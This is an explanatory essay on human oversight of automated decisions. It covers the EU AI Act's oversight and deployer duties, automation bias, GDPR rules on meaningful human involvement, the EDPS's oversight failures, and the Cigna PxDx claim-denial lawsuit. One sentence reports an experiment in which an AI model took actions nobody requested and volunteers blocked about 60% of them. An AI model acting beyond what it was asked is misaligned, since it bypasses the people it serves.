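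Screening centres could keep two readers for a random sample of low-risk scans, but this would reveal a problem slowly because cancers are so rare. If a centre double-read 4,400 such scans a year and the second reader found one extra cancer in every 2,000, she would find about two a year, too few to show whether the software had got worse. Interval cancers would give a better estimate, but only after a delay of up to two years. A quicker test is to run each new version of the software on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known. If the new version gives low scores to cancers that the old one ranked as high-risk, the centre can restore double reading before it uses the new version for screening.

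## What do laws require, and how are review records used?

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions automation bias by name. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

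According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Lawmakers postponed the Annex III date by 16 months and the Annex I date by a year in a set of 2026 amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

### Who has to do what?

The amended text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, puts the first duty on the *provider*, the company that develops the system. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output.

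The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

If the aid that wrongly diagnosed a faulty chlorine probe at the waterworks were a high-risk AI system, its maker would have to enable the operator to question a diagnosis, perhaps by showing the flow meter on the same screen. The waterworks would have to choose an operator who understands chlorine dosing and has the authority to overrule the aid. But neither article limits how many diagnoses she must check in an hour or how many other jobs she does at the same time.

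Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. The students in Skitka's study and the pilots in Mosier's usually followed false messages even though they knew the automation could be wrong.

Article 14's most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person caught 80% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, 4% would get past both. If they always missed the same difficult ones, 20% would get past both, the same share as with one person checking.

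### Does anyone have to measure the catch rate?

Neither article requires anyone to measure what share of a system's errors its overseers catch. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify how effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that testing for compliance will be complex.

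In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, called for clear, standardised ways to measure whether human oversight works (*TechDispatch #2/2025*). This call suggests that no accepted standard existed at the time.

A provider could therefore point to a stop button, a clear manual and a training course without knowing whether anyone catches errors. Planting errors could show what share reviewers catch, but a single legal minimum for that share would make little sense. If one output in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 200 errors get through in every 100,000 outputs. If only one in 10,000 is wrong and reviewers catch half, five get through. The second system lets through 40 times fewer errors, even though its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. A limit on the rate of errors that get through,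 adjusted for the harm they do, would be more useful.

Six months of logs may also be too few to show a decline in the catch rate. With ten planted errors a month, as in the earlier example, detecting even a large decline takes eight months of results before it and eight months after.

### When does a person's involvement count?

Under data-protection law, it matters whether a person really made a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation might try to escape the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

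European regulators said in joint guidelines in 2018 that human oversight of an automated decision must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender has the final say.

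The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, if people can contest them and request human intervention. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that for human involvement to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against other factors and have real influence over the result. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated.

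Under that guidance, an employer has good reason to keep review records, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading. The EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the approval rates for AI agents, judging the officers from this figure requires knowing how often the system was wrong.

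A reviewer can also meet the legal tests and miss an error. In the Berlin life-support experiment, most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it, and they were free to reject it. The tests can identify a reviewer who has no real power or never looks at the evidence, but they don't measure how many errors a conscientious reviewer misses.

### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

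The EDPS lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about human oversight, covering the technology, the people, and how the two interact. One is that a system will hand control to a person when it meets a case it cannot handle. The system may not detect such a case, or its makers may not have given it any way to hand over control.

Another assumption, that people with the formal power to overrule a system can use it, does not always hold. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

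Reviewers may also have goals that conflict with careful review. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent them debt notices. According to the EDPS, many employees processed these notices without checking them properly because management rewarded volume over accuracy. An experiment with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals found that they put their company's interests before fairness. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not.

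The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate its argument, so they don't show how common such failures are. The EDPS also presents the projected images used at airports as a way to keep operators vigilant, but Buser's study did not test that effect.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies don't provide the intended protection. They can also do harm, because a government may adopt a flawed algorithm on the assurance that a person will correct its mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person can be blamed instead of whoever chose the system.

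The law could require evidence that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, as Green himself proposed. Under his plan, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and support its form of oversight with empirical evidence, and the public would review both before the agency could go ahead. The EDPS also discusses a proposal for organisations to test how well their overseers perform and publish the results.

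An evidence requirement would address much of Green's criticism. It would favour arrangements supported by evidence like that from the Swedish breast-screening trial. The evidence would need regular updates, since reviewers may check less after years with a reliable system. Such evidence would not settle whether a government should use a system at all. The EDPS argues that systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned, however good their reviewers are.

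Green's first premise is also too strong if he means that people never provide useful oversight. Volunteers in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of an assistant's unrequested actions. That would be a poor reason to deploy a dangerous assistant, but the oversight would be worth having if people were going to use the assistant anyway.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. Company documents showed that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags the claim if the two do not match under Cigna's rules. A doctor could then reject the claim without opening the patient's file.

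At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. A minute on each would take 5,000 hours.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short to read a medical file, but a doctor who spent one minute on a list of 50 similar claims and rejected them all would have the same average. A minute might be enough to confirm that Cigna's rules exclude a certain test for a certain diagnosis, but not to find the one patient among the 50 whose medical history justified the test. The meaning of the average therefore depends on what the doctor was supposed to decide.

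Cigna is contesting a class action in California over how it denied claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients argue that Cigna promised decisions by physicians but had its doctors rubber-stamp denials in batches. They say California law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not prove the patients' case even if it were correct, though it gives no figure of its own in this filing. It says PxDx was meant to speed up approval of covered services, and that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They could also reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the treatment was necessary.

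Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs pursue their claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and violated California's unfair competition law. The judge dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another left the case in August 2026.

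On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent about three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 and mentions an earlier order setting the trial for 30 November 2027. The court has not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

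If the law requires a doctor to judge each patient's case, reliable records showing that doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim would be strong evidence that Cigna broke the law, even if every denial was correct. The records would be much weaker evidence of how many denials were wrong. Independent doctors could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the denied claims with the full medical files.

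### Records as surveillance and as targets

An employer can use the records that show whether a doctor opened a file to see what she did all day. The logs are personal data about her, so data-protection law covers them as well as the decisions she reviews. If the employer used AI to score her from her clicks, that system could itself be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

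Close monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to object. The EDPS warns that people may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. If a reviewer knows that her manager can see each rejection but will probably never hear of an error she approved, she has a reason to approve doubtful items.

Targets create a further problem because staff can meet them without checking anything. A reviewer can reach a minimum dwell time by waiting. Suppose her employer expects her to reject 3% of items, and 10 of her 1,000 items this month are faulty. If she rejects 30 at random, she will meet the target but catch only 0.3 of the 10 faulty items on average, and her colleagues will have to deal with nearly 30 needless rejections. She could meet a maximum rejection rate by approving everything.

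Employers can limit these problems in several ways, each with its own drawback.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | Its drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give managers only team averages | They cannot rank or single out reviewers | One failing reviewer can go unnoticed |
| Keep the records out of decisions on pay and promotion | Staff gain less by faking activity | Careful review earns no reward |
| Show individual results only to the reviewer and a trainer | Those who need help can get it | Staff must trust that managers will not see the results |
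| Log details for a random sample of items | The employer collects less data about each person | A decline takes longer to detect |

Team averages protect privacy better than keeping individual records out of pay decisions does, because an employer that ignores the logs when it sets salaries can still read them. But keeping the records out of pay decisions protects their accuracy at least as well, and it preserves information about individuals, which can matter because a team's average can hide one person's steep decline, as in the earlier example of eight reviewers.

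An employer could combine the two by giving managers the team's results and letting a trainer see each person's catch rate. The trainer would offer help to anyone with persistently poor results, and would move them to other work only if the errors they missed could do serious harm. This arrangement is based on reasoning about incentives, not on a trial, and some airports instead reward or penalise screeners for their scores. If an employer does attach consequences to a measure, the catch rate for planted errors is a better choice than dwell time, because waiting does not help anyone find a fault, but the employer would still have to count needless rejections.
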